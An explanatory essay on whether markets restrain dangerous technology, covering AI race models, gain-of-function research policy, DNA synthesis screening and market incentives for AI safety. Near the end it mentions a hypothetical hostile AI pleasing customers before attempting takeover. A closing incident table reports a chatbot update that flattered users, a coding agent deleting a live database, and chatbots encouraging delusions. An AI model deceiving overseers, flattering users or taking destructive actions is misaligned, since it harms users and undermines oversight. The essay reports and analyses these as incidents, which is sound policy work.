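Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify a race between three AI firms. The race takes place during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a firm's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any firm wipes out the stakes of all three. Gan compares the race with a rule that sets the same share for every firm to maximise their joint payoff.

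| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One firm follows the common rule alone | 0.06% for that firm, 35% for the others | 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Best common rule that delays takeoff by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

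If one firm cuts its research to the level the common rule would require, its rivals slow down only partly. The resulting reduction in risk is about 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound every firm. A firm that gave up almost all its research would lose most of its chance at the prize, so few would do it voluntarily.

A common rule works better because it removes the reason to hurry. Firms acting together accept another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0025, which offsets what they lose by waiting at Gan's discount rate. A racing firm counts only a third of the danger it adds, which triples the threshold to 0.0075. Delay also reduces its chance of winning the prize, which adds another 0.075. The firm therefore refuses any month of delay that lowers the hazard by less than about 0.083, some 33 times the threshold for firms acting together. Gan finds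 that if every firm published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace, although real publication would be slower and less complete.

Many of the numbers are assumptions. Gan took the three companies, the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgment. Gan also assumed that racing firms spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore calculates how much a rule would help if firms raced this fast and the result were this dangerous, but it provides no evidence that real firms will race this fast or that the danger would be this great. The calculation also depends on the AI Futures Project's guess about how much strict safety requirements would reduce the risk, which Gan used to set the productivity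 of safety research.

If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so the rule's benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the assumed chance is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, the firms don't race as Gan assumed, however strong the contest between them. The common rule is also extreme, because spending 0.06 percent of computing power on research is nearly a halt. Takeoff still ends within six years, but only because the model lets computing power double every six months regardless.

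The firms in the table always spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety. If every firm had to spend 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent in a race and 4.1 percent under a common rule. Without a limit on speed, the racing firms would offset some of the extra safety by going faster. Gan does not expect the White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so each firm would still gain as much from speeding up.

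### Where the models disagree

| Model | What each firm chooses | What it loses in a disaster | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | All future profits | Firms stop late, or never if they distrust each other |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Its speed at every moment | All future profits | Low hazard leads to racing, high hazard to pacing |
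| Choi and colleagues | Whether to release or test first | Part of the damage, as liability | Firms may release too early or wait too long |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | More than winning is worth, if there are many firms | More firms bring more risk |
| Polborn | How tightly to restrict its technology | A fixed amount, compared with the prize | Two rivals are the most dangerous number |
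| Gan | Its share of computing power for research | Its whole stake in the industry | One firm's restraint achieves far less than a common rule |

The disagreement over how the number of firms affects risk comes from different assumptions about how competition creates danger. In the AGI model, safety and speed draw on the same resources, and splitting these among more firms leaves less for safety. In Polborn's model, the only drawback of safety is a weaker product, and an extra player matters only by changing each one's chance of winning. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two firms to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Those figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same as firms join. If each new firm brings its own hazard, every firm may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases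 Gan calculated. Polborn's result requires the danger to depend only on the most reckless player. The other two models seem closer to the truth for AI, because each additional developer is another place for an accident to happen.

The models also differ on what one firm can achieve by holding back. In *Racing to Ruin*, a single firm that stops at the right moment can end the race, because its rival sees the stop and knows that it is permanent. Gan's firms choose their speed once and cannot react to what their rivals do, so one firm's restraint has a limited effect. It can even backfire, because rivals that expect a small slowdown may speed up slightly if the prize is small compared with the rest of their business. A cautious company can therefore do more good when its rivals can see that it is holding back, trust it to continue and still have time to respond.

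Greater danger makes firms more careful in both of Fudenberg and Koh's main models, as the market's defenders would expect. But it can make them less careful if the danger remains after they stop or if a rival would cause the disaster anyway, because a firm that holds back then gives up profit without becoming much safer.

Fudenberg and Koh, Polborn and Gan all assume that firms know how large the risk is. In the first example, a firm that believed the hazard rate was half its true level would carry on for 12.3 years instead of 10. By then the chance of disaster would be 73 percent, and the firm would still think it had stopped in time to protect its profits.

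## Dangerous biological research and commercial biotechnology

The firms in those models take risks to win a prize. Research that makes dangerous germs more dangerous has rarely offered one, and governments have paid for most of it. This is probably the best case for the view that markets restrain harmful technology, because a laboratory that had to find customers for such work would usually have found none.

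Gain-of-function research alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait, and most of it poses little danger. The dispute is over gain-of-function research of concern, which may make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous to people. This research became a public controversy in 2012, when scientists reported strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 often kills the people it infects, but it has rarely spread between people.

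### Who pays

In the United States, most of the money for this research comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The number of projects is small, though it depends on the definition. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them. In 2017 NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services, set up a special review for the riskiest proposals, and by 2021 it had considered only three. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that agencies paused 40 projects in 2025 under a broader definition. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

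Nobody has a comparable count of private projects. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) repeats an older recommendation that a single federal body assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. By December 2025 the government had not created such a body. Few private projects are publicly known, but most private laboratories have had no duty to report them, so the government's share of this research may look larger than it is.

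The evidence on biological weapons is clearer, because states ran all the large programmes. The United States began one in 1943. George W. Merck, president of a drug company, directed the agency that launched it, but the only customer was the military. President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 governments agreed on a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that supposedly made civilian drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

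No private investor would have paid for all this without a government contract, which supports the claim that states sustain harmful work that markets would drop. But the American programme ended after 26 years even though no one was losing money on it. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that giving them up might discourage other countries from building their own. The Soviet leadership had the same information about nuclear weapons and made the opposite choice, so a comparison between states and markets depends a good deal on which state is used.

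A private group can also fund dangerous research without having customers for it. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons, using its members' donations and the profits of its businesses. It failed, and later killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Losses on the weapons could not have stopped the cult, because it never meant to sell them.

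### What the research has produced

GAO reviewed the results of gain-of-function research of concern and concluded that scientists had learned more from it about how pathogens infect people, spread and cause disease. There was broad agreement that the research can be dangerous, but GAO found none on how far it had led directly to vaccines or drugs, including those for COVID-19.

That finding is weaker evidence of failure than it may appear, because GAO mostly collected informed opinions about the benefits, which nobody seems to have measured. It found 11 relevant publications, of which seven were commentaries and only two were research articles. It added seven reports and policies and interviewed eight experts.

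Virologists who defend the research regard it as a public good, meaning that everyone can use it and nobody can easily charge for it. If scientists know which genetic changes help a bird virus spread among mammals, health officials can watch for those changes on farms and start work on a vaccine sooner. People who are spared a pandemic as a result are not charged for that protection. Some benefits also take years to appear. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives the example of the scientists who recreated the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Critics accused them of promising vague future benefits, but the scientists later argued that their work had helped officials manage the 2009 flu pandemic.

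The defenders are right that firms would neglect such research even if it were very valuable. March's complaint that public money protects the research from scrutiny doesn't refute this, since useful public goods such as street lamps also need public money. However, the public-good argument only explains why the research has no buyers, and doesn't show that it is worth its risks.

Suppose a project adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of detecting the next flu pandemic early, and an early warning would save $1 trillion. The expected benefit to the public is $100 million, but no company could collect that money. Suppose the project also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is also $100 million, so the project breaks even for the public. It would be well worth doing if the benefit were ten times larger and reckless if the benefit were ten times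 smaller, but a firm would turn it down in either case. Firms are therefore right to reject some of this research only by accident, and they would also reject research that could save millions of lives.

### When private investors pay

Private investors and companies do fund dangerous biological research when they see a possible product. In 2018 a team led by virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta reported making horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that is not known to threaten people and may have died out in nature. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, paid for the work because it wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

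Critics objected that the world already had smallpox vaccines, and that the paper would help anyone who wanted to bring back smallpox itself, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. If they were right, the harm to people outside the company could be enormous, yet its investors could still reasonably hope the vaccine would sell. The vaccine had not reached the market by 2025.

Tonix's likely customer, however, was the state, because governments buy nearly all smallpox vaccine, mostly for stockpiles. The company was using private capital to pursue a public contract. A supporter of markets could fairly say that the project would not have existed without that prospect. Many useful vaccines also depend on the prospect of government purchases, so ending public grants would not end private work aimed at public buyers.

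Drug companies also have commercial reasons to do some research that is close to the dangerous kind. A firm that wants to sell an antiviral drug has to study how the virus might become resistant to it, and regulators expect to see the results. In January 2023 Pfizer said that it had done such studies for its COVID-19 treatment in a secure laboratory, and denied doing gain-of-function research in developing its vaccine. These studies protect patients, and they also show how hard it is to tell harmless work from dangerous work by who paid for it.

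Universities can also fund research with their own money. In 2022 Boston University was criticized for an experiment that combined parts of two coronavirus variants, though many biologists thought the critics had exaggerated the danger. The university replied that it had not needed to clear the work with the government beforehand because it had paid for the experiments itself, which was a fair description of how American oversight works.

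### Rules that follow federal money

Washington mostly regulates this research as its funder. The main steps since 2014 all have that form.

| Date | Step | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause on funding for certain influenza, SARS and MERS experiments | Federally funded projects |
| December 2017 | End of the pause, with a special review of the riskiest proposals | Proposals seeking HHS money |
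| May 2025 | Executive order suspending money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research until a new policy is ready | Federally funded projects |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal money for such research, with outside review of borderline cases | Federally funded projects, with some duties for the institutions that host them |

On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued the strictest policy so far. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of pathogens, whereas this one covers research on any biological agent if the work has one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or recreating an extinct pathogen, and could seriously harm society. Scientists must attest in writing whether their proposals meet this definition. A single independent body will review possible cases, normally within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have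 declared safe. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products.

Violating the policy can cost a scientist or an institution their current federal funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding. A university that receives $300 million a year from these programmes could therefore lose $1.5 billion in future funding over one project, so a cautious administrator will refuse any project that comes close to breaking the rules. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, said in a report carried by Huxiu that the policy would chill all research on infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter control, thought that its vague wording could make it either too strict or too lenient.

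Some infectious disease experts, however, warn that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparedness for outbreaks (Martonicz, 2026, *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*). Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

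The same penalty has no effect on a company that takes no federal money. The United States Government only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures, and warned that failing to do so might affect their eligibility for later grants and contracts. A university that receives federal life sciences money must report dangerous gain-of-function research to its main funding agency each year, even if a company pays for the research. If a firm sponsored a project like the horsepox one at an American university today, the government would probably learn of it but could not use the funding ban to stop it. If the firm did the work in its own laboratory without federal support, the policy would not require it to tell anyone.

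According to a footnote to the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would take new legislation, and privately funded research is left to a working group. In the meantime, federal law controls who may possess, use and transfer certain listed pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. But that law covers only what is listed, and the July policy moved away from lists because they can miss new dangers. NIH's general biosafety rules, like its funding rules, depend on NIH support. The NIH (2026) draft of August would extend the biosafety rules to naturally occurring disease agents and toxins, but still only at institutions that NIH supports.

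The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, although its dates conflict. One section gives agencies 120 days to publish their guidance, which makes the deadline 17 November, and another gives them 180 days, or until mid-January 2027. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told scientists that projects already on hold would stay on hold until the agency issued its own requirements. The delay does little harm if a project is dangerous, but a tuberculosis project that an official flagged by mistake could go without money for more than a year and a half.

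### Charging research for its expected harm

A ban treats every project in a category alike, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that important research justifies more risk than trivial research. They propose adding a price for the risk to the cost of each grant. Reviewers would still compare a proposal's scientific merit with its cost, but the cost would include the expected harm to the public.

They price only the harm because it is easier to estimate than the benefits. After the 2014 pause, the government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to weigh the risks and benefits of the disputed research. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words. An analyst can list the steps by which a virus might escape and estimate each one from accident records and disease models, but can't do the same for discoveries that nobody has made yet. Grant committees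 already compare projects with uncertain benefits routinely, so they need no new method for judging them.

Suppose one flu project costs $1 million and carries an expected harm of $4 million. A rival project would study much the same question with a safer virus, at a cost of $1.2 million and with an expected harm of $50,000. A committee that sees only the budgets may choose the first. If the application also includes the price of the risk, the totals are $5 million and $1.25 million, and the first project would need four times the expected scientific value to win. The university also has a reason to buy better equipment if this lowers the charge for risk.

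When research goes wrong, people outside the laboratory currently pay for the damage. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped through faulty drains at Pirbright in England, where a government institute shared a site with a private vaccine maker. Prosecutors could not recover damages because they could not prove that any particular party had been negligent. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a hidden subsidy to laboratories, paid at random from disaster budgets that give no control over the laboratories' risks.

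They suggest two ways to set the price. A central body could estimate the expected harm and charge laboratories for it, which would also work for deliberate misuse, for which a court might never find the laboratory liable. Or the law could make laboratories strictly liable for accidents and require them to insure, which would give insurers a financial incentive to price the risk accurately. The insurance has to be compulsory because most universities would be unable to pay the damages from a major outbreak.

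The size of the charge depends on estimates that scientists dispute. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated that a year of work on a dangerous, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion, the charge would be $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and no such laboratory would open. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu experiments, replied with a far lower estimate that accounted for his laboratory's precautions. If the chance were 1 in a billion, the charge would be $10,000 a year, which any grant could cover. Pricing cannot resolve this disagreement, but it does force someone to state and defend an estimate, which neither a ban nor an ordinary grant requires.

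A pandemic could also cost more than the whole private insurance industry can pay. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion in capital worldwide, while the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that lawmakers would have to cap liability, but a cap leaves most of the expected harm out of the insurance premium. If the annual chance of a $10 trillion pandemic is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. With liability capped at $10 billion, the insurer expects to pay only $1 million a year, a thousandth of the harm.

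American nuclear power has operated under such a system since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators must buy as much insurance as the market offers, and the industry as a whole must cover more than $10 billion beyond that. Operators do not have to set aside this second sum in advance, so it might not be available after a disaster. Farquhar and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as a safer source of funds. Investors put up the money at the start and earn interest on it, but lose some or all of it if the disaster occurs. These bonds could raise the cap, though hardly to trillions of dollars, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that regulators would remain essential for the worst cases.

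A charge could also make laboratories hide their accidents, as DuPont hid its water tests. Farquhar and colleagues would either forbid insurers from raising a laboratory's premium because it had reported a recent accident, or keep such reports out of the central body's calculations. This protects honest reporting, but a careless laboratory then pays no more than a careful one until someone finds another way to tell them apart.

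The charge could deter risky projects even if the state ultimately paid for it. If the state raised research budgets by the same total, laboratories on average would be no poorer, but risky projects would still cost them more than safe ones. Only the insurance version would have much effect on private work, because firms that do not apply for grants would not face a price attached to grant applications. Screening by journals is a weak substitute for the charge. None of the 127 life sciences journals in a 2012 survey cited by Farquhar and colleagues reported having refused a paper on security grounds.

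### Selling DNA to strangers

The same field includes a commercial market in synthetic DNA, in which companies make particular stretches of DNA to order for biologists. Researchers use it to develop drugs, crops and tests for disease, and almost every order is harmless. To keep dangerous material from the few people who might misuse it, a supplier can compare each order with known threats and check who the customer is.

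This screening costs the seller money, while the benefit is spread over everyone who might otherwise fall ill. Suppose a supplier fills 100,000 orders a year at $100 each and makes $10 on each one, and screening costs $3 an order. Screening every order would cut its annual profit from $1 million to $700,000. A rival that skips screening could charge $97 and earn the same $7 an order, and an honest customer would receive the same DNA from either supplier.

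Suppose that without screening, there is a 1 in a million chance each year that one of the supplier's orders leads to an outbreak costing $1 trillion. Screening that prevented this would save society an average of $1 million a year, more than three times its cost. But a firm worth $200 million can lose no more than that, so the protection is worth only $200 a year to its owners. These numbers are invented, and real screening costs vary with the product and how many orders need human review. But even if the risk were a thousand times higher, the owners' own losses would not justify screening.

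Many suppliers screen orders anyway. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals and private organisations began looking for ways to prevent misuse. By the mid-2000s these organisations had written screening software for companies to use voluntarily. In 2009 several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol and say they account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The US government published its first guidance, also voluntary, a year later. Free software from non-profit groups has since made the first check cheaper, but companies still have to pay people to investigate doubtful orders and customers.

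The voluntary system is better evidence for the market's defenders than the absence of customers for bird flu experiments. Firms in a competitive business accepted a cost to protect strangers before any law required it. They may also have had selfish reasons. An attack using one company's DNA could bring harsh regulation on all of them, a milder form of shared disaster risk, and large drug companies may prefer a supplier with a reputation to protect. The system suggests that such motives can lead most of an industry to take precautions when the cost is a few percent of the price.

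Screening by most suppliers may not be enough, however, because someone planning an attack can look for a supplier that does not screen. If suppliers with 80 percent of the market screen their orders, the danger may fall by much less than 80 percent, whereas pollution falls by 40 percent when 40 percent of shoppers buy clean kettles. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and enough secrecy that a malicious buyer cannot easily tell which of the others would fill an order. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain, since delaying every order by a week would harm medicine.

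### Using the government's purchases

The US government has tried to reward careful suppliers of synthetic DNA by restricting which suppliers the scientists it funds can buy from. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life sciences grants could buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. The executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the framework. On 5 November 2026, well past the order's deadline, the White House issued a stricter version.

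The older framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements of compliance. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, a federal standards agency will now test and approve the screening services, and HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers. Listed suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep their records for at least eight years. The biosecurity organisation NTI explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the rules take full effect in October 2027, and that a grantee who breaks them can lose federal funding for up to five years.

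This can make screening the more profitable choice. If 60 percent of the imaginary supplier's orders come from federal grantees, refusing to screen would cost it $600,000 a year in profit, twice the cost of screening everything, so it will screen even if it doesn't care about pandemics. A competitor that sells only to private companies and individuals loses nothing by refusing, and saves the $300,000 that screening would cost. NTI makes the same criticism, and notes that the policy's own preamble describes responsible firms having to compete with others that skip safeguards.

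Firms that already screen want a law that requires their rivals to screen too. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers, Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The manufacturers would benefit commercially, because a universal rule would add little to their own costs and much more to those of competitors that do not screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage, among the dangers. A standard that only the largest companies could afford to meet would be bad for science. But a rule that stops rivals from undercutting a firm's safety measures also meets a public need, provided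 that the standard is no more expensive than necessary.

One of several bills before Congress, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and tests by people posing as dangerous buyers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Such a law would cover private buyers, whom the funding rules don't cover, and a future president could not withdraw it as easily as a White House policy. Foreign suppliers would also have to screen or give up their American sales. Hopkins thinks this could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, because few large suppliers would want to lose the American market.

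## AI products and the harms their buyers notice

A biologist who orders synthetic DNA receives the same product whether or not the supplier screens its other customers. But if a travel agency buys an AI system that gives travellers wrong answers, the agency has to deal with the complaints and will eventually look for another supplier. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to make their products behave well, and some people expect this to prevent most of the harm that AI might do.

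### The optimistic case

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed damages for near misses, made this argument in a Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He expects many organisations to supply many AIs, with strong competitors in each area and mostly gradual progress. He predicts that customers will choose the AIs that do what they want, and that suppliers will test their systems closely, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their systems cause. If an AI acts on values that nobody intended, its maker and its customers "mostly pay the price", so both will watch for trouble. He thinks the worst failures would resemble managers stealing from a firm's owners, which rarely threatens anyone else.

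Hanson accepts that competition sometimes leads firms to pollute or to cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, but he calls such cases rare. Where an AI failure might hurt outsiders more than the firm, he would extend liability and perhaps require insurance. Pollution shows that the total harm to outsiders can be large even if he is right that most products do little. AI agents, which use websites and write software on their own, can also affect people who never bought them far more easily than a household appliance can.

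In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a company would have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI do what its makers intend, to win commercially. The methods of the time relied on people judging an AI's work, and nobody can judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated to understand. Aschenbrenner doubted that a company could deploy such a system across the economy without being sure it would obey the law. He expected the press, employees, boards and governments to block its release if many experts thought it might destroy humanity. He compared this to the coronavirus pandemic, which American society seemed to ignore in February 2020 and answered with lockdowns a few weeks later.

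Suppose a company expects to earn $100 billion from an AI system, but without a convincing solution to alignment there is a 50 percent chance that the government will block it. A solution is then worth $50 billion to the company. The company will still release the system without one if the extra work would take so long that rivals would capture more than half of the market.

Buyers want AIs that obey the law, but the fear of extinction puts pressure on firms mainly through the public and the government. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore mostly about firms preparing for restrictions they expect, and it is weaker the less they expect them. DuPont, for example, looked for substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s but largely stopped when new regulation seemed unlikely. An AI company also needs people to believe that its system is safe, and a persuasive but mistaken demonstration could convince them.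 Aschenbrenner also raised the problem that companies might keep valuable alignment techniques secret, leaving their rivals' systems more dangerous.

### AIs that do not stay within the law

Hanson's critics say that he assumes AIs will remain within the legal order. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), a reply to another of his posts from that spring, objects to his comparison between AIs and large organisations. Hanson regards big companies as "super-intelligences" that people already keep under tolerable control. The reply argues that an AI could be far more intelligent than any company, so experience with companies is little help in working out how to control it. Customers can leave a company and courts can fine it, but neither could restrain a system able to overpower them.

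In the Quillette essay, Hanson argues that people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and that AIs could obey it for the same reasons. A group of AIs that seized other people's property would also have to worry about becoming the next target. This reasoning holds as long as somebody is strong enough to punish them. Hanson thinks somebody will be, because he considers it very unlikely that one AI could quickly become more powerful than everyone else.

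In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson wrote that nearly every business tracks its revenue closely and would soon notice if unhappy customers were leaving. A commenter who writes software replied that companies catch faults on payment and registration pages, where they can measure the lost revenue, but miss many others. The commenter also did not expect a hostile superintelligence to reduce a company's revenue before it tried to take over. Until then it would have every reason to please its customers, so good sales would not be evidence that it was safe.

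People also dispute whether companies can choose an AI's values at all. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Linkpost: What Are Reasonable AI Fears by Robin Hanson, 2023*, one commenter said that current technology was nowhere near allowing this. Another answered that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, behaved much more as people wanted than it had before it was trained on human feedback. That improvement is evidence for Hanson, since customers wanted it and companies supplied it. It is weaker evidence of how a more capable system would behave when nobody could check its work.

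### Safety that sells and safety that does not

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, distinguishes safety work that improves a product's performance from safety work that does not. Competition rewards the first kind, because a lab that neglects it loses customers. The second kind takes money and staff from work that helps the lab win, and Dafoe expects labs to neglect it more as competition intensifies.

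Dafoe uses "intensity" to mean how much a little extra effort raises the chance of winning. Suppose two labs are competing for a $1 billion contract, and one has ten engineers working on safeguards that protect strangers from its AI agents. The safeguards save the lab $10 million in expected lawsuits and save the strangers $200 million in expected harm, but buyers do not care about them. If the lab is far ahead, moving the engineers to the product would raise its chance of winning by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1 million, so it keeps them on safeguards. If the labs are level, moving them might raise the chance by 5 points, which is worth $50 million, so the lab moves them.

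One objection is that buyers often pay more for safety, as they do with cars and baby products, so competition is harmful only when a product endangers outsiders. Dafoe agrees that danger to outsiders can make the problem much worse. But the lab in the example would give up $10 million of its own protection to improve its odds even if no outsiders were at risk. Buyers also do not always want much safety for themselves. In 1956, only about 2 percent of Ford's customers paid extra for seat belts.

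Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, gave an early account of how market, legal and regulatory incentives combine in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They asked why drug companies, which, like AI companies, gain from being first, do not race to sell unsafe medicines. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe medicines expensive for the company that sells them.

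They expected all three incentives to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model any more than passengers can inspect an aircraft's software, and even the model's developers may not understand it well. Some of the harm falls on people who are not buyers, as when a biased program for deciding who stays in jail before trial hurts the accused rather than the court that bought it. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and AI companies can move abroad. If progress is very fast, market feedback and lawsuits may come too late.

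Askell and colleagues thought that many AI companies would prefer to take less risk than a race pushes them to take, which makes safety a problem of cooperation. Companies could agree to keep up their spending on safety while competing to build better systems. Such agreements are easier to keep when companies trust one another, and when a company that keeps its word loses little if a rival breaks its own. They also acknowledged that being first may be worth less in AI than people assume, since followers can learn from a leader's mistakes. If so, companies would have less reason to cut corners.

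### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many businesses that sell AI products pay a supplier for access to a model and adapt it, as a travel agency might do for its chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much such businesses and their supplier spend on preventing ordinary errors, such as bad advice or abusive language.

The supplier first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each business over the fee. Each business adds any further safety training it thinks worthwhile, then competes for customers. Only the businesses are fined or lose reputation when accidents happen. This is realistic for some errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada, not the maker of its chatbot, to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

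A business's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/*N*^*β*,

where *N* is the total safety training behind its version of the model, *b* is the cost of accidents that training can prevent, and *β* is how quickly training prevents them. The business adds training until the next bit costs more than the profit it brings. If *λ* is the price of training and *A* is the profit the business loses when its unit cost rises, that happens at

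*N* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

When a business has fewer accidents, its costs fall and it takes sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are only a transfer. *A* is therefore larger for one business than for the industry, by a factor of

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*),

where *m* is the number of businesses and *γ* is how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five businesses, a similarity of 0.8 and *β* equal to 1, each aims for about 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximise their joint profit. With two businesses and a similarity of 0.5, the excess is only 15 percent. This is a clear case of competition working as Hanson says it does.

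The level of safety training that maximises the businesses' joint profit may still be too low for everyone else. An appendix to the paper considers harm to consumers that the businesses do not pay for. In the five-firm example, if training can prevent all of this harm, the businesses train too little once the harm exceeds about 22 percent of what the same accidents cost them. Harm to outsiders would have a similar effect. Adding rivals can also lower the total amount of safety training, because competition reduces profits and leaves each business with less to protect.

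The supplier's safety training benefits every business that uses the model, but the supplier bargains over fees only after paying for the training, so it collects only part of the gain. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of the amount of training, and the supplier has equal bargaining power and charges a flat subscription. It then keeps half of the gain and does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. If it charges for each unit of use instead, it does about an eighth of the industry's best amount in the five-firm example.

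That need not make the final products less safe. The businesses make up the shortfall as long as doing so is profitable, so the main result may be that five companies each pay for work the supplier could have done once. Moving part of the existing liability to the supplier does not help in the model, because the supplier raises its fees to match. A minimum safety standard increases training if it is above the level firms would choose anyway, but a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

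Tsoy excludes catastrophes and assumes that more safety training reliably reduces accidents. The results therefore apply to a chatbot that misstates a refund policy but not to a system that behaves well in testing and then does something disastrous.

### Complaints, lawsuits and hacked websites

Several well-known incidents in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of these arguments.

| Incident | Who suffered | Cost to the company | What changed |
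|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes ChatGPT flatter its users, April 2025 | Customers | Embarrassment | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
| Replit's coding agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | A customer | A refund and bad publicity | Replit separated test databases from live ones |
| Teenagers come to harm after long conversations with Character.AI's chatbots | Users and their families | Lawsuits, settled on undisclosed terms in January 2026 | The company ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 |
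| ChatGPT allegedly encourages delusions and suicide | Mostly users and their families | Suits by families and by state attorneys general | OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025 |
| Grok makes sexualised pictures of real people, January 2026 | Mostly outsiders | Temporary bans in three countries, and official investigations | xAI restricted the editing of pictures of real people |
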